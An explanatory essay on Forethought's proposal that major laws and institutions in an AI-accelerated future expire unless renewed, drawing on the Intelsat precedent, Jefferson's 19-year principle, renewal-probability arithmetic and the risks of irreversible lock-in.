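Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set term, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Because AI could fit decades of change into a few years, the term could instead end after a fixed amount of computation. Forethought thinks this approach suits questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as who should own resources in space, what rights AI systems should have, and perhaps how to govern a project to build AGI.

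Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought has considered as a model for an international AI project, is a precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join, because joining didn't commit them forever to an organisation led by the United States.

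Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. He had calculated that most of the adults alive at any one time would be dead by then, so new people would decide whether to renew the constitution and laws. If the people in power stopped dying, the same group could approve its own rule every 19 years.

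An expiry date is therefore useful only if renewal might fail. With 20-year terms, an arrangement must be renewed 50 times to last 1,000 years. If it has a 90% chance of winning each vote, it has a 0.5% chance of lasting that long, but a 99% chance per vote raises this to 61%. The voters must be independent of those in power, and power must actually lapse if they vote no. Lock-in escape velocity makes this harder, because a ten-year mandate gives its holders enough time to prepare to ignore the vote at the end. A temporary council would need limits on what it could do during its term, such as a ban on retraining the military's AI systems to obey its members.

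Some of Forethought's other proposals would delay decisions that are hard to undo. Treaties could temporarily forbid countries and companies from claiming resources in space, or make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Governments could slow the most rapid period of AI progress to give institutions time to react. Countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could strengthen their position so that no single country ends up with all the power. Forethought warns that it has not examined these ideas in depth and that some may be harmful.

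Keeping everything open is also risky, because a reversible arrangement can give way to an irreversible one. If a democratic world has a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a permanent dictatorship, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. People who want to preserve the ability to change course may therefore have to make one exception and permanently ban anyone from removing that ability. They would need a way to enforce the ban, and whoever controlled enforcement would hold the kind of lasting power the ban was meant to prevent.
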